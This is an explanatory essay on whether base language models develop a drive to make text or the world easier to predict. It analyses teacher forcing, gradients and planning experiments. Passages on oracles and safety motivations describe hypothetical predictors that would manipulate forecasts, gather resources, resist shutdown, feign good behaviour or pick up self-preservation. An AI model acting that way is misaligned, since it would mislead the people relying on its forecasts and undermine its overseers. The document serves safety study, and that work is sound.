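# Do base language models acquire a drive toward low prediction loss?

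## What would it mean for a language model to seek low prediction loss?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each thing that might come next. Its developers train it on a very large body of existing writing, gradually adjusting the network so that it gives more probability to what the writing actually contains. They track progress with the prediction loss, a number that is high when the network gave little probability to the words that came next and low when it gave them a lot. In the first stage of training, the network is adjusted only to lower this number.

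Such training might simply make a network good at predicting, or it might also give the network its own drive toward low loss. A network with that drive would use any influence it had over what it must predict next to make the text, or even the world the text describes, more predictable.

### Tokens, bits and sampling

Language models work on *tokens*, which are common chunks of text such as short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training procedure. The network's weights (its adjustable numbers) start at random values. The network takes a sequence of real text and, at each position, gives probabilities for the next token using only the tokens before it. A formula scores those probabilities against the actual next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the real sequence slightly more probable.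 The hope is that the regularities the network learns will also hold in text it wasn't trained on.

The score for a single token is its *surprisal*: minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, in bits. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat", each word is one token, and the model has read the first three words. It gives "on" a probability of 1/2, then "the" 1/2, then "mat" 1/16. The surprisals are 1, 1 and 4 bits, so the three tokens cost 6 bits, or 2 bits each on average. That average is the *prediction loss*, or *log loss*:

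loss = (1/T) × Σ −log₂ p(token t | all earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens. Had the model given "mat" a probability of 1/4, the total would have been 4 bits. As Greene explains, the total is also the smallest number of bits in which anyone with a copy of the model could store the text and recover it exactly, which is why people often describe these models as compressors.

Raising 2 to the power of the loss in bits gives the model's *perplexity*. A loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, as if the model faced four equally likely tokens every time. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing models from different developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likes the idea but warns that scores depend on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A claim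 that some text is "easier to predict" must therefore be made relative to a fixed model that scores the text.

A *base model* is a network that has had only this next-token training. The assistants that most people use have also had a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Reinforcement learning scores what a model produces, so it can reward things that next-token training does not. Base models are the cleaner case because their training measured only loss on existing text.

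During that training, a base model only gives probabilities for the next token. The formula scores them, and the real next token then becomes part of the input, even if the model gave it a low probability. The model generates text only when it is in use. A program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities (this is *sampling*), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Free-running generation* repeats this loop, with the model's own sampled tokens as its input. The user can also change the rule for drawing tokens, for instance by always taking the most probable one. This can make the output much duller without changing the model, so dull text may be due to the rule rather than the model.

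One more quantity is needed. Even a perfect predictor has some loss when the text itself is uncertain. The *entropy* of a source is the average surprisal for a predictor that knows the source's probabilities exactly. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. For a source with true probabilities p and a model with probabilities q,

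expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here H is the entropy of the source, and D is the number of extra bits of loss caused by errors in the model's probabilities. D is zero only when those probabilities are exactly right. In free-running generation with plain sampling, the source is the model itself, so D is zero and the average loss on its own text equals its *entropy of generation*. This measures how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it, not how closely the text resembles human writing. For example, a model that wrote only the letter "a" forever would have zero loss.

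### Predicting well and making prediction easy

Loss can fall because the model gets better at predicting the source, which shrinks D, or because the source gets easier to predict, which shrinks H. Much of the confusion about this subject comes from failing to distinguish the two, often by describing both as "the model minimises loss".

Someone who says that a language model seeks low prediction loss may only mean that it predicts text well, which anyone can check by scoring it on documents it has not seen. Or they may mean that training selected the model for predicting well. That is a fact about the model's history, and it doesn't by itself imply that the model makes any effort to bring accuracy about, just as thermometers that pass a factory's accuracy test do nothing to keep a room at a steady temperature.

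In the remaining sense, which is the only one that counts as *loss-seeking*, a model chooses outputs because they make later inputs easier to predict, and does so more than the training data warrants. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* identifies the difference between optimising accuracy and steering text toward predictability as one of the most common sources of confusion about these models.

Suppose a base model has just generated the opening of a ghost story. If it continues in ordinary prose, its loss might average 3 bits per token. It could instead start repeating one sentence, "The house was quiet", and once the repetition was under way, the loss would fall to perhaps 0.1 bits per token. Suppose also that human writers start such a refrain at this point in one story out of 1,024, so that the refrain's first token has a loss of 10 bits. Over a hundred tokens, the total loss would be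 about 300 bits for the ordinary story and about 20 for the refrain. A faithful predictor would still start the refrain in only one sample out of 1,024, because that is how often people do it. A loss-seeking model would start it far more often, because the next ninety-nine tokens would have such low loss.

Dull text is evidence that a model seeks low loss only if the model produces it more often than the training data warrants. If the prompt already contains half a page of refrain, a person would probably have written more of it, so a model that continues the refrain is just predicting.

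A comment on the same essay simplifies the case to two tokens. If the first token is 0, the second is always 0, but if the first is 1, the second depends in some complicated way on the earlier text. Suppose 0 comes first in 30% of the real texts with a given beginning. A faithful model gives 0 a probability of 30%, while a loss-seeking model gives it more, say 60%, because the next token is then easy to predict. The commenter argued that ordinary training puts no pressure on a model to do this, and a short derivation confirms this for training on fixed text.

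### Incentive, tendency and drive

"Seek" is a slippery word too, since it can carry claims of very different strength.

An *incentive* exists when the behaviour would lower the loss that training measures. This is a property of the training set-up, so one can often establish it before any model exists, by working out whether the set-up would record a lower loss for a model that steers toward easy text than for one that doesn't.

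A model has a learned *tendency* toward the predictable if its outputs lean that way more than the data warrants. To look for one, an experimenter could give a model the first halves of many human documents, sample second halves from it, and compare their loss with that of the halves people wrote. If the sampled halves had lower loss, loss-seeking would be only one possible explanation. The model might have learned the wrong probabilities, small errors might have accumulated as it ran on its own text, or the rule for drawing tokens might have favoured safe choices. By definition, a loss-seeking model makes a choice because it makes the later text easier to predict, so the choice should change when the later text becomes harder and everything else stays the same.

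A *drive*, as used here, is a pattern of behaviour that shows up across settings and works by varied means. A model with a drive toward low loss would do more than write dull stories. If its output decided which of two documents it had to predict next, it would favour the simpler one. In conversation with a person whose reply it would then have to predict, it would ask a question with an obvious answer. If an experimenter blocked one of these methods, it would use another. The model need not feel anything to have such a drive, but a single odd habit would not be enough to establish that it has one.

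A training set-up can contain an incentive that the model never learns to act on, because the learning algorithm never finds the behaviour. A model can also develop a tendency without any incentive for it, as a side effect of something else that training rewarded. So evidence that a model repeats itself doesn't show that training rewards repetition, and some model might repeat itself even if training provably doesn't reward it.

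Base models also produce text about people who want things, and those wants are not evidence about the model as a predictor. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that a model predicting power-seeking people will output power-seeking actions, but that those actions seek power for the person portrayed and not for the predictor. The same is true of predictability. If a character in a story begs for a quiet life in which nothing unexpected happens, the model has portrayed a familiar kind of character, which doesn't show that the model seeks predictable text. A predictor that sought low loss would make every character's text more predictable, including the text of characters who want disorder.

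### Why people asked

Writers on AI safety took up this question around 2019, largely through older work on *oracles*, hypothetical AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle's answers still affect the world, even if it seems safer than a system that acts in the world. For example, a forecast can come true because somebody made it. The researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a system that simply predicts the next item in a sequence could replace an oracle trained with a reward. Armstrong (2019) then extended the discussion to such systems in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*.

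That August, Byrnes (2019) described in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* how a system that learns by filling in missing text could begin to give manipulative answers instead of plain predictions if its inputs depended on its own earlier outputs. Byrnes noted that this condition did not hold for the language models of the day, which received documents in a fixed order whatever they predicted. Byrnes did not know whether such models would ever behave this way, and called the question a "homework problem" to be answered by experiment.

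A predictor that did seek low loss could do harm through its predictions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the general worry that an oracle judged by its accuracy has an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm. A person must choose between two actions and hopes for a certain outcome. The first action has a 1/2 chance of producing it and the second has a 1/4 chance. The predictor forecasts the chance of success for each action, the person takes the one that looks better, and log loss scores only the forecast for that action. If both forecasts are honest, the person takes the first action and the predictor's expected loss is 1 bit. If the predictor instead claims that the first action has only a 1/5 chance of success, while forecasting the second honestly, the person takes the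 second and halves their chance of success. The predictor's expected loss drops to 0.81 bits, because the second action's outcome is easier to predict and the false forecast is never scored.

Hudson mentions inflation, crime and health care as areas where forecasts already change what they forecast, and repeats a remark from earlier work that dead people are more predictable than living ones. This argument concerns what a very capable predictor would do, and it assumes that the predictor's score depends on outcomes it can influence. But it explains why safety researchers cared about a question that might otherwise seem to be only about repetitive text. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a model whose outputs take no account of their effects has no instrumental reason, meaning no reason that serves a further goal, to gather resources, prevent its own shutdown or feign good behaviour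 in order to defect later. A strong enough drive toward low loss could give a model all of those reasons, since a predictor with more control over its surroundings could make them easier to predict.

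## Does training on fixed text reward a model for making later text easier to predict?

Training on fixed text does not reward a model for making later text easier to predict, because the model's predictions don't change the text that follows. If the model favors easy continuations anyway, its loss on the current token rises and its loss on later tokens doesn't fall. A short proof shows this, but it relies on assumptions that some training set-ups break. It also covers only what training rewards, not everything a trained model might do.

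### Teacher forcing and the training loss

People use "next-token prediction" to mean both training and free-running generation. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) insist on distinguishing the two. Feeding a model the true earlier tokens during training is called *teacher forcing*.

If a training document continues "The cat sat" with "on", the next input is "The cat sat on", even if the model gave "down" a probability of 90%. The model's prediction doesn't change the text, so favoring "down" can't make the rest of the sentence easier to predict.

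*Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out that teacher forcing follows from scoring a model by the probability it gives to whole documents. That probability is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on, so each later token is already conditioned on the true tokens before it.

Write x for a document, x_t for its token at position t, and x_<t for everything before that position. Let p(x) be the document's frequency in the training data, and q_w(x) the probability that a model with weights w gives it. The document's total loss is

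ℓ_w(x) = Σ_t −log₂ q_w(x_t | x_<t) = −log₂ q_w(x)

and training tries to lower the average of this over the data:

L(w) = Σ_x p(x) ℓ_w(x)

Bachmann and Nagarajan write the same objective, except that they maximise log probability instead of minimising its negative. The weights w appear in ℓ_w(x) but not in p(x), because the documents existed before training began.

### What the gradient contains

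To decide how to adjust the weights, the training program computes the *gradient*, which gives the change in loss for a tiny change in each weight. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. L(w) is a sum of products, and by the product rule its gradient has a part for each factor:

∇L = Σ_x p(x) ∇ℓ_w(x) + Σ_x ℓ_w(x) ∇p(x)

The sum containing ∇p(x) would reward a model for changing which documents it has to predict. On fixed text, changing the weights doesn't change how often any document appears, so ∇p(x) is zero for every document and the sum is zero. The remaining sum raises the probability of each document's actual next token given the actual tokens before it, and none of its terms reward a prediction for its effect on later inputs.

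Now suppose the training program scored the model on its own samples instead. The frequency of each text would then be the probability that the model writes it:

S(w) = Σ_x q_w(x) ℓ_w(x)

∇S = Σ_x q_w(x) ∇ℓ_w(x) + Σ_x ℓ_w(x) ∇q_w(x)

Here the extra term remains, because changing the weights changes what the model writes. The other term, the sum containing ∇ℓ_w(x), is zero. Since ℓ_w(x) is minus the logarithm of q_w(x), each q_w(x) ∇ℓ_w(x) equals −∇q_w(x) times a constant, and these add up to zero because the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1. The whole gradient therefore comes from changing which texts the model writes. Training makes texts with high loss less likely and texts with low loss more likely. Since ℓ_w(x) covers the whole text, an early token can lose probability because of high loss a hundred tokens later.

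Including a model's output in the training data isn't enough to produce the extra term. If a programmer sampled some text from the model and then trained on it as an ordinary document, the program would compute only the sum containing ∇ℓ_w(x). That sum averages to zero over fresh samples, so it doesn't move the weights in any direction on average. The model is rewarded only if the training procedure also assigns credit to the choice of what to write.

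### A two-token example

Take documents of two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, the second token is one of eight, all equally likely, which costs 3 bits. After B, it is always the same token, which costs nothing. Suppose the model already knows these rules for the second token, and let a be the probability it gives to A. On fixed data, the expected loss per document is

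0.6 × (−log₂ a) + 0.4 × (−log₂(1 − a)) + 0.6 × 3

The last part, 1.8 bits, does not depend on a. Six documents in ten begin with A however little probability the model gives it, and each of those still has a second token that costs 3 bits. On the model's own samples, the expected loss is

a × (−log₂ a) + (1 − a) × (−log₂(1 − a)) + a × 3

and now the last part shrinks whenever a does. An honest model sets a to 0.6. A model that steers toward the easy branch might set it to 0.1.

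| Scored on | Probability of A | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 1.80 bits | 2.77 bits |
| Fixed data | 0.1 | 2.05 bits | 1.80 bits | 3.85 bits |
| Own samples | 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 1.80 bits | 2.77 bits |
| Own samples | 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.30 bits | 0.77 bits |

So the same change raises loss by 1.08 bits per document on fixed data and lowers it by 2 bits on the model's own samples. On fixed data, the slope at the honest setting of 0.6 is exactly zero, so training doesn't move the model away from it. On the model's own samples, lowering the probability of A by 0.01 from that setting reduces loss by about 0.024 bits, and a model that followed this slope all the way would write only B and have zero loss.

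Scoring a model on its own samples doesn't always favour B. If the model started out giving A a probability above 8/9, training would favour A instead, because the first token would already be so predictable that making it more so would lower the loss by more than the harder second token would raise it. This kind of scoring rewards predictable text in general, and which predictable text gradient descent moves toward depends on where the model starts.

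In the earlier ghost story example, if the model raised the refrain's probability from 1/1,024 to 1/2, its average loss on its own stories would fall from about 300 bits to about 156. Its average loss on the human stories would rise by about 1 bit, because nearly all of them continue in ordinary prose and the model would now give that prose half the probability it should.

### Why looking ahead doesn't change the best prediction

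One could object that training adds up the loss over a whole document, so a model should make a slightly worse prediction now if that leads to much better ones later.

The answer depends on log loss being a strictly proper scoring rule. A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is *proper* if no forecast has a better expected score than the probabilities the forecaster believes, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse one. If the forecaster believes p and reports q, the expected log loss is H(p) + D(p‖q). Log loss is strictly proper because the error term D is positive unless q equals p.

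Over a whole document, the expected loss splits into one such pair for every position:

L(w) = Σ_t E[ H(p(· | x_<t)) + D(p(· | x_<t) ‖ q_w(· | x_<t)) ]

where E averages over the real beginnings x_<t. The entropies come from the data, and so do the beginnings over which the formula averages. The model's predictions affect only the D terms, and each of those is zero when the prediction at that position matches the true probabilities. A predictor concerned only with the next token and a predictor concerned with the whole document would therefore give the same answer at every position. A worse prediction now buys nothing later, because the later terms don't depend on it.

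This assumes the model has enough capacity to get each prediction right separately. A smaller network may have to divide its computation between nearby and distant tokens, which can make some predictions less accurate, but this trade-off still doesn't reward it for putting easier tokens into the text.

Training that rewarded the probability a model gave to the true token, rather than the logarithm of that probability, would produce overconfident models even on fixed text. In the two-token example, a model that gave the true probabilities would average 0.52 on the first token, and one that put all its probability on A would average 0.6. But this training would push the model toward A, the branch with the harder second token, so even an improper scoring rule doesn't reward a model for making later text easier to predict.

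A model trained on fixed text can still think ahead. A commenter on *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a description of a fierce orange predator from India, ending with "The animal in the cage is". GPT-3 preferred "a", which fits "tiger", to "an". When the description was of a clever orange ape from Indonesia, GPT-3 was split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", and it wrote "orangutan" after either one. The commenter's explanation was that many people do write "a orangutan". To predict the article well, a model has to anticipate the noun. Another commenter replied that this foresight still serves to predict the very next token. A loss-seeking model would instead shift toward whichever article tended to lead to the more predictable animal.

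If every next-token probability is exactly right, sampling one token after another reproduces the documents at their true frequencies, as Bachmann and Nagarajan note. So the ideal result of this training isn't dull text either. In the two-token example, the ideal model's loss averages 2.77 bits on its own samples, the same as on the training documents.

### The missing causal path

We can reach the same result without numbers by tracing which things can affect which. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such questions with *causal influence diagrams*. Arrows in these diagrams run from causes to effects, and special marks show the decision under study and the *utility*, the quantity that the decision-maker maximises.

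They define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X by supposing that X took the value it would have had under a different decision, while all other effects of the actual decision stayed the same. The incentive exists if this would change the expected utility under every optimal way of deciding. They prove that some choice of numbers for a diagram creates such an incentive if and only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision to X and from X to the utility.

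One example from Everitt and colleagues is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system can affect its reward by changing the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks might be easier to predict, which would give the system an incentive to show posts that stir up strong emotions. They propose instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user, so that changing the user's opinions doesn't increase the reward.

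For a base model, the decision is the choice of weights and the utility is minus the loss. The weights affect the predictions, which affect the loss. The documents supply both the inputs and the correct next tokens. The predictions don't affect the documents, so there is no path from the predictions through later inputs to the loss, and by the theorem there can be no incentive to control those inputs. Scoring the model on its own samples adds this path, because each prediction affects the sampled token, which becomes part of the later inputs and so affects the later loss. The path only makes an incentive possible, but the two-token example shows that the incentive can be strong.

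The diagram does contain a path from the weights, through the network's internal computation at early tokens, to the loss at later tokens. So training can reward early computation that helps the network predict later tokens, even though it can't reward changing the text.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) had already drawn ordinary supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) in this way in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, with no arrow from the system's answer to the correct one. They added that after training, the system continues to act as if its answer had no effect on the correct one, even where it does. That is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. It assumes that the trained system is an agent that still pursues its training objective, yet they call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction" when all learning happens before use.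 They justify the assumption on the grounds that it predicts how such systems behave, so it is useful only if those predictions are correct.

### A model in three parts

The two-token case about 0 and 1 came from a comment by Caspar Oesterheld on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. The full version of Oesterheld's toy model separates the parts of a network that training adjusts in different ways. The data consist of triplets: some text x, a first token z1 and a second token z2. The model has three components:

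y = f(x)

prediction of z1 = g1(y)

prediction of z2 = g2(y, z1)

The component f turns x into an internal summary y that both predictions use. Sharing f is efficient because both predictions require interpreting the same text. The training program adjusts g1 using only the loss on z1, g2 using only the loss on z2, and f using both losses. g2 receives the true z1 from the data.

Suppose z2 is easy to predict when z1 = 0. Assigning extra probability to z1 = 0 would still worsen the loss on z1. Only that loss adjusts g1, so training never pushes g1 to assign the extra probability.

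Oesterheld also considers whether g1 might encode information in its output that helps g2. Let z1 be the x-th Fibonacci number and z2 the next one, and suppose that g1 is large enough to compute Fibonacci numbers but g2 is not. For x = 10, g1 could output 55.0000000000034. The final digits, 34, are the preceding Fibonacci number, and g2 could add 55 and 34 to get the answer, 89. Training doesn't produce this behavior, because g2 never receives g1's output. If g1 did start adding such digits, training would remove them, since they make the prediction of z1 less accurate.

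Oesterheld argues that even if g2 did read g1's output during training, g1 would not be trained to help predict z2, because the updates to g1 would still not depend on the loss on z2. The true inputs matter more for f, because training also adjusts f using the loss on z2. If g2 read g1's output instead, and the gradient ran back through that output, training would push f to make g1 output something useful for predicting z2. A programmer could prevent this with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction that blocks the gradient at a chosen point.

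That pressure would still differ from a reward for easy text, because the correct z2 would still come from the data. The model could at most give itself information that helps predict z2. In the two-token example, writing B in place of a real A would not make the document's second token more certain. A reward for easy text appears when the model's output also changes the later tokens it has to predict.

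### What the result assumes

The derivation needs three conditions. How often each document appears in training must not depend on the model's weights. The model must predict the true next token from the true earlier ones. Nobody may select models or adjust the training process based on the effects of the models' outputs.

The last of these is easy to overlook because a developer can break it without changing the training loss. Suppose a laboratory trains ten models on the same fixed text and keeps the one that assigns the lowest loss to its own generated stories. The laboratory's choice rewards predictable stories, even though no single training run does. Choosing the model with the lowest loss on unseen human documents would be harmless because those documents are also fixed. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS* mentions a more automatic version, in which an outer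 learning process adjusts an ordinary supervised learner according to the learner's results. This can also produce a model that takes its own effects into account.

Training that meets all three conditions is *consequence-blind*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar term "consequence-invariant" for its proposed way of training a system called Scientist AI. The system's updates would depend only on a fixed dataset and its starting assumptions. Its outputs in use would never feed back into its training, and its developers would not choose which later predictors to keep based on the outcomes of its use. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the predictor can still forecast how an action might change the world, but bringing about that change would not improve its training score.

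Ordinary base-model training gives a model little reward for making later text easier to predict, as long as the text is fixed. Whether it is fixed becomes less certain once language models have written or influenced some of it. Reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning departs more clearly from training on fixed text. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* made this point about OpenAI's o1, where each token the model writes becomes an input to its later reasoning and can affect its final score.

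### What training rewards and what a model does

Even when all the conditions hold, a trained model may fall short of the ideal predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task where teacher forcing itself causes the failure. The model gets a list of connections that form several separate paths from one starting point, and it must write out the path that reaches a given goal. During training it sees the correct earlier steps, so it can get every step after the first by looking up the one connection that leads onward from the previous point. It learns this shortcut but not how to choose the first step, which requires tracing the path back from the goal. Both network designs they tested, the Transformer and Mamba, failed in this way on new problems of the same kind. Training never rewarded this departure from the data, and the bad first step is not an attempt to make the rest more predictable,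 since all the paths are equally easy to follow from the second step on.

Models can also pick up unrewarded behaviour through imitation. Bengio and colleagues warn that models trained to predict human writing may acquire human drives such as self-preservation. This is one reason their proposed system would record most writing as something that somebody claimed rather than as fact. They also don't treat the lack of a reward as sufficient for safety. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but the proof relies on further assumptions, including that dangerous predictors are very rare among the networks that training could start from. Without a reward, training doesn't directly favour harmful behaviour, but that doesn't settle how likely it is to produce such behaviour anyway.

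The loss L(w) averages only over beginnings that occur in the training data. If every training document starts with A or B, the loss is the same whether the model's predictions after a first token C are sensible, random or tilted toward the most predictable text. Those predictions depend on how the network generalises from the documents it was trained on. Real training data are far more varied, but a model that runs for long enough on its own tokens will write beginnings that no training document contains.

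## Does preparing for later tokens amount to seeking low loss?

Language models often work on later tokens before they reach them. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", for example, it already retrieves facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites this finding as evidence that training optimises accuracy over a whole document and not just on the next token. Such preparation lowers later loss, but it is not a drive toward low loss, because it improves the model's later predictions without changing the text to be predicted.

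### How later losses reach earlier computation

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called its *hidden state*. *Attention* layers let the computation at one position use the hidden states of earlier positions. What the network computes at token 5 can therefore affect the loss at token 50.

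The training program follows this dependence backwards. Imagine that each position i had its own copy of the weights, w_i, and write ℓ_j for the loss at position j. The gradient for the copy at position i is then

∂ℓ_i/∂w_i + Σ_{j>i} ∂ℓ_j/∂w_i

The first term improves the prediction at position i. The sum adjusts the computation at position i so that its hidden states are more useful to later positions. In a real transformer, all positions share one set of weights, so training adds up these gradients over every i.

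Every token still comes from the document, so training on the summed loss can reduce D, the later loss due to the model's own errors, but not H, the uncertainty of the text itself.

A network with limited capacity may still lose some accuracy on the present token by preparing for later ones, but the gradient doesn't bias its errors toward text that is easier to predict. In the earlier two-token example, where A came first 60% of the time and led to the harder second token, such a network might give A a probability of 55% or 65%. An estimate of 55% adds about 0.007 bits of loss per document and 65% adds about 0.008, and neither makes the second token easier to predict.

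### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tried to distinguish two reasons why hidden states could help with later predictions. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something at one token that is useless there but helps to predict a later token. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the network computes only what helps with the present token, and this also turns out to be useful later. Only pre-caching depends on the gradient from later losses.

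So they used *myopic training*, which removes that gradient. Each position can still read the earlier hidden states, but the training program treats them as constants, so a later loss never adjusts the computation that produced them. The *myopia gap* is the loss of a model trained this way minus the loss of a model trained normally. If breadcrumbs fully explained the preparation for later tokens, the gap would be close to zero.

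The first experiment used an artificial task that a small network can hardly do without pre-caching. At each of 64 positions, the network receives a random number x and a bit z, which is 1 with probability p. The correct output is x when z is 0, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers when z is 1. A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing sin(10x) for each number as it arrives, even though the current output doesn't need it, and adding up ten stored values whenever z is 1. Without the stored values, it has to compute all ten sines at once in its last layer.

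With p = 0.3, the ordinary model's loss was 0.0030 and the myopic model's was 1.03. This loss measures numerical error, not bits, and a model that always answered zero would have a loss of 1.26. Even with p = 0.01, when the task never uses about nine in ten of the stored values, the ordinary model's loss was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10. Wu and colleagues also found sin(10x) in the ordinary models' hidden states after the first layer, where it would appear under the pre-caching solution.

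These networks pre-cached heavily, but they had no way to seek easy inputs, because the numbers and coin flips were random and the networks' outputs never became inputs. So a network can do a lot of computation to reduce loss on later tokens without seeking low loss.

The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter design of OpenAI's GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages, cut to 64 tokens each.

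| Model | Earlier hidden states it can read | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Its own, with gradients from later losses | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Its own, without those gradients | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Those of the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier states | None | 5.33 |

These losses use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. The myopia gap is 0.12. Access to earlier hidden states lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept about 94% of that benefit, which suggests that predictions of later tokens relied mostly on breadcrumbs. The locally myopic model could devote all its computation to the present token because another network had already prepared the earlier states. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model gave up very little present accuracy to prepare for later tokens.

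Pre-caching mattered more in larger networks. Wu and colleagues took eight models from Pythia, a family of base models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and trained each one further, once with the gradients from later losses and once without. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap between the two versions grew with model size. Part of that gap may come from having to adapt to a new training method, since all eight models had already been trained the ordinary way. Later losses also had less influence than the immediate loss. In the 410-million-parameter model, their gradient stayed smaller throughout the original training.

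*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, that showed a similar trend. Researchers there trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Blocking the gradients hurt performance very little at the smallest size and more as the models grew. The post gives no figures and warns against treating the experiments as strong evidence, but the trend is in the same direction as the Pythia results. All of these models, and all of those in Wu and colleagues' experiments, were trained only to predict.

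Wu and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, each padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. The extra zeros were trivial to predict, which left the computation at those positions free for the multiplication. With the longer padding, the ordinary network improved and got 99% of the products of two five-digit numbers right, while the myopic network, whose training didn't reward computing ahead for later tokens, fell from 39% to 5%. So a network can benefit from easy tokens in its input, but training didn't reward the ordinary network for adding any, because the data fixed the number of zeros.

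### Choosing "a" or "an"

Looking ahead doesn't always require pre-caching. GPT-3's choice of article before "tiger" or "orangutan" is one example. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, gave another in a comment that a reader copied under the company's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Claude, Anthropic's tuned assistant, answers "An astronomer" when someone asks what you call a person who studies the stars. Olah pointed out that even a model trained purely on prediction has an incentive to work out the noun before choosing the article.

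Suppose that after "Someone who studies the stars is", 90% of writers put "an astronomer" and the rest put "a" followed by some other noun. A network that ignored the upcoming noun might rely on how common each article is in English generally, and give "an" 20% and "a" 80%. Its average loss on the article would be 2.12 bits. A network that worked out the likely nouns would give "an" 90%, for an average loss of 0.47 bits. The whole reduction comes on the very next token, so the network gives up no accuracy there by looking ahead. By Wu and colleagues' definitions, its early representation of "astronomer" is a breadcrumb.

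A network that sought low loss would give "an" a probability above 90%, because "an" makes the noun certain while "a" leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. On fixed text, the extra probability would only raise the network's loss, as in the two-token example.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for the mechanism in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They mostly used tuned versions with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and searched for *features*, patterns of internal activity that they could match to a concept. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model activated features for "accountant", which in turn activated features that promote "an". Switching off such features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", amplifying them fivefold made "an" more likely.

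Hanna and Ameisen also tested base versions of the models on the same task. Those with at least 1.7 billion parameters chose "an" correctly somewhat more often than the tuned versions did, although they did worse on a similar task with "is" and "are". Hanna and Ameisen compared only the models' answers, not their features, but the result suggests that a model doesn't need tuning to choose an article based on the upcoming noun.

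The two smallest tuned models always chose "a", although they could often produce the right noun once they had the right article. They favored the more common article even when it didn't fit the noun they would otherwise have written. If anything, choosing the wrong article makes the noun harder to predict, so the mistake is a failure to look ahead rather than a sign of loss-seeking.

### Writing toward a rhyme

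Rhymes are a harder case, because a model may choose several words to reach a later one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a tuned model, completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the planned word had affected the middle of the line as well as its ending. In a sample of 25 poems, they activated the features for a word of their own choice at the line break, and Haiku ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined,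 perhaps because their tools missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

Haiku wrote "like a starving" partly because of where those words led. This resembles loss-seeking, but a faithful predictor of poetry should do the same thing. Human poets choose words that lead to their rhymes, so a predictor can estimate the next word by considering where the poet may be heading:

P(next word) = Σ_e P(e) × P(next word | e)

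Here e runs over the possible last words of the line, and all the probabilities also depend on the text so far. Suppose poets who have written this first line end the second with "rabbit" half the time and with "habit" the other half. At one point in the second line, "like" comes next in 60% of the "rabbit" lines and 10% of the "habit" lines. A faithful model gives "like" a probability of 35%. Now suppose "rabbit" lines are easier to predict. A loss-seeking model might raise the probability of "rabbit" to 80%, which would raise the probability of "like" to 50%. Both models write toward an ending, but the loss-seeking one picks the easier ending more often than poets do.

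Lindsey and colleagues changed the planned word, and the line changed with it. Their experiments show that the plan influences the line, but not whether Haiku had favoured "rabbit" because it made the line easier. Because Haiku is a tuned model, the experiments also can't show what prediction training alone produces.

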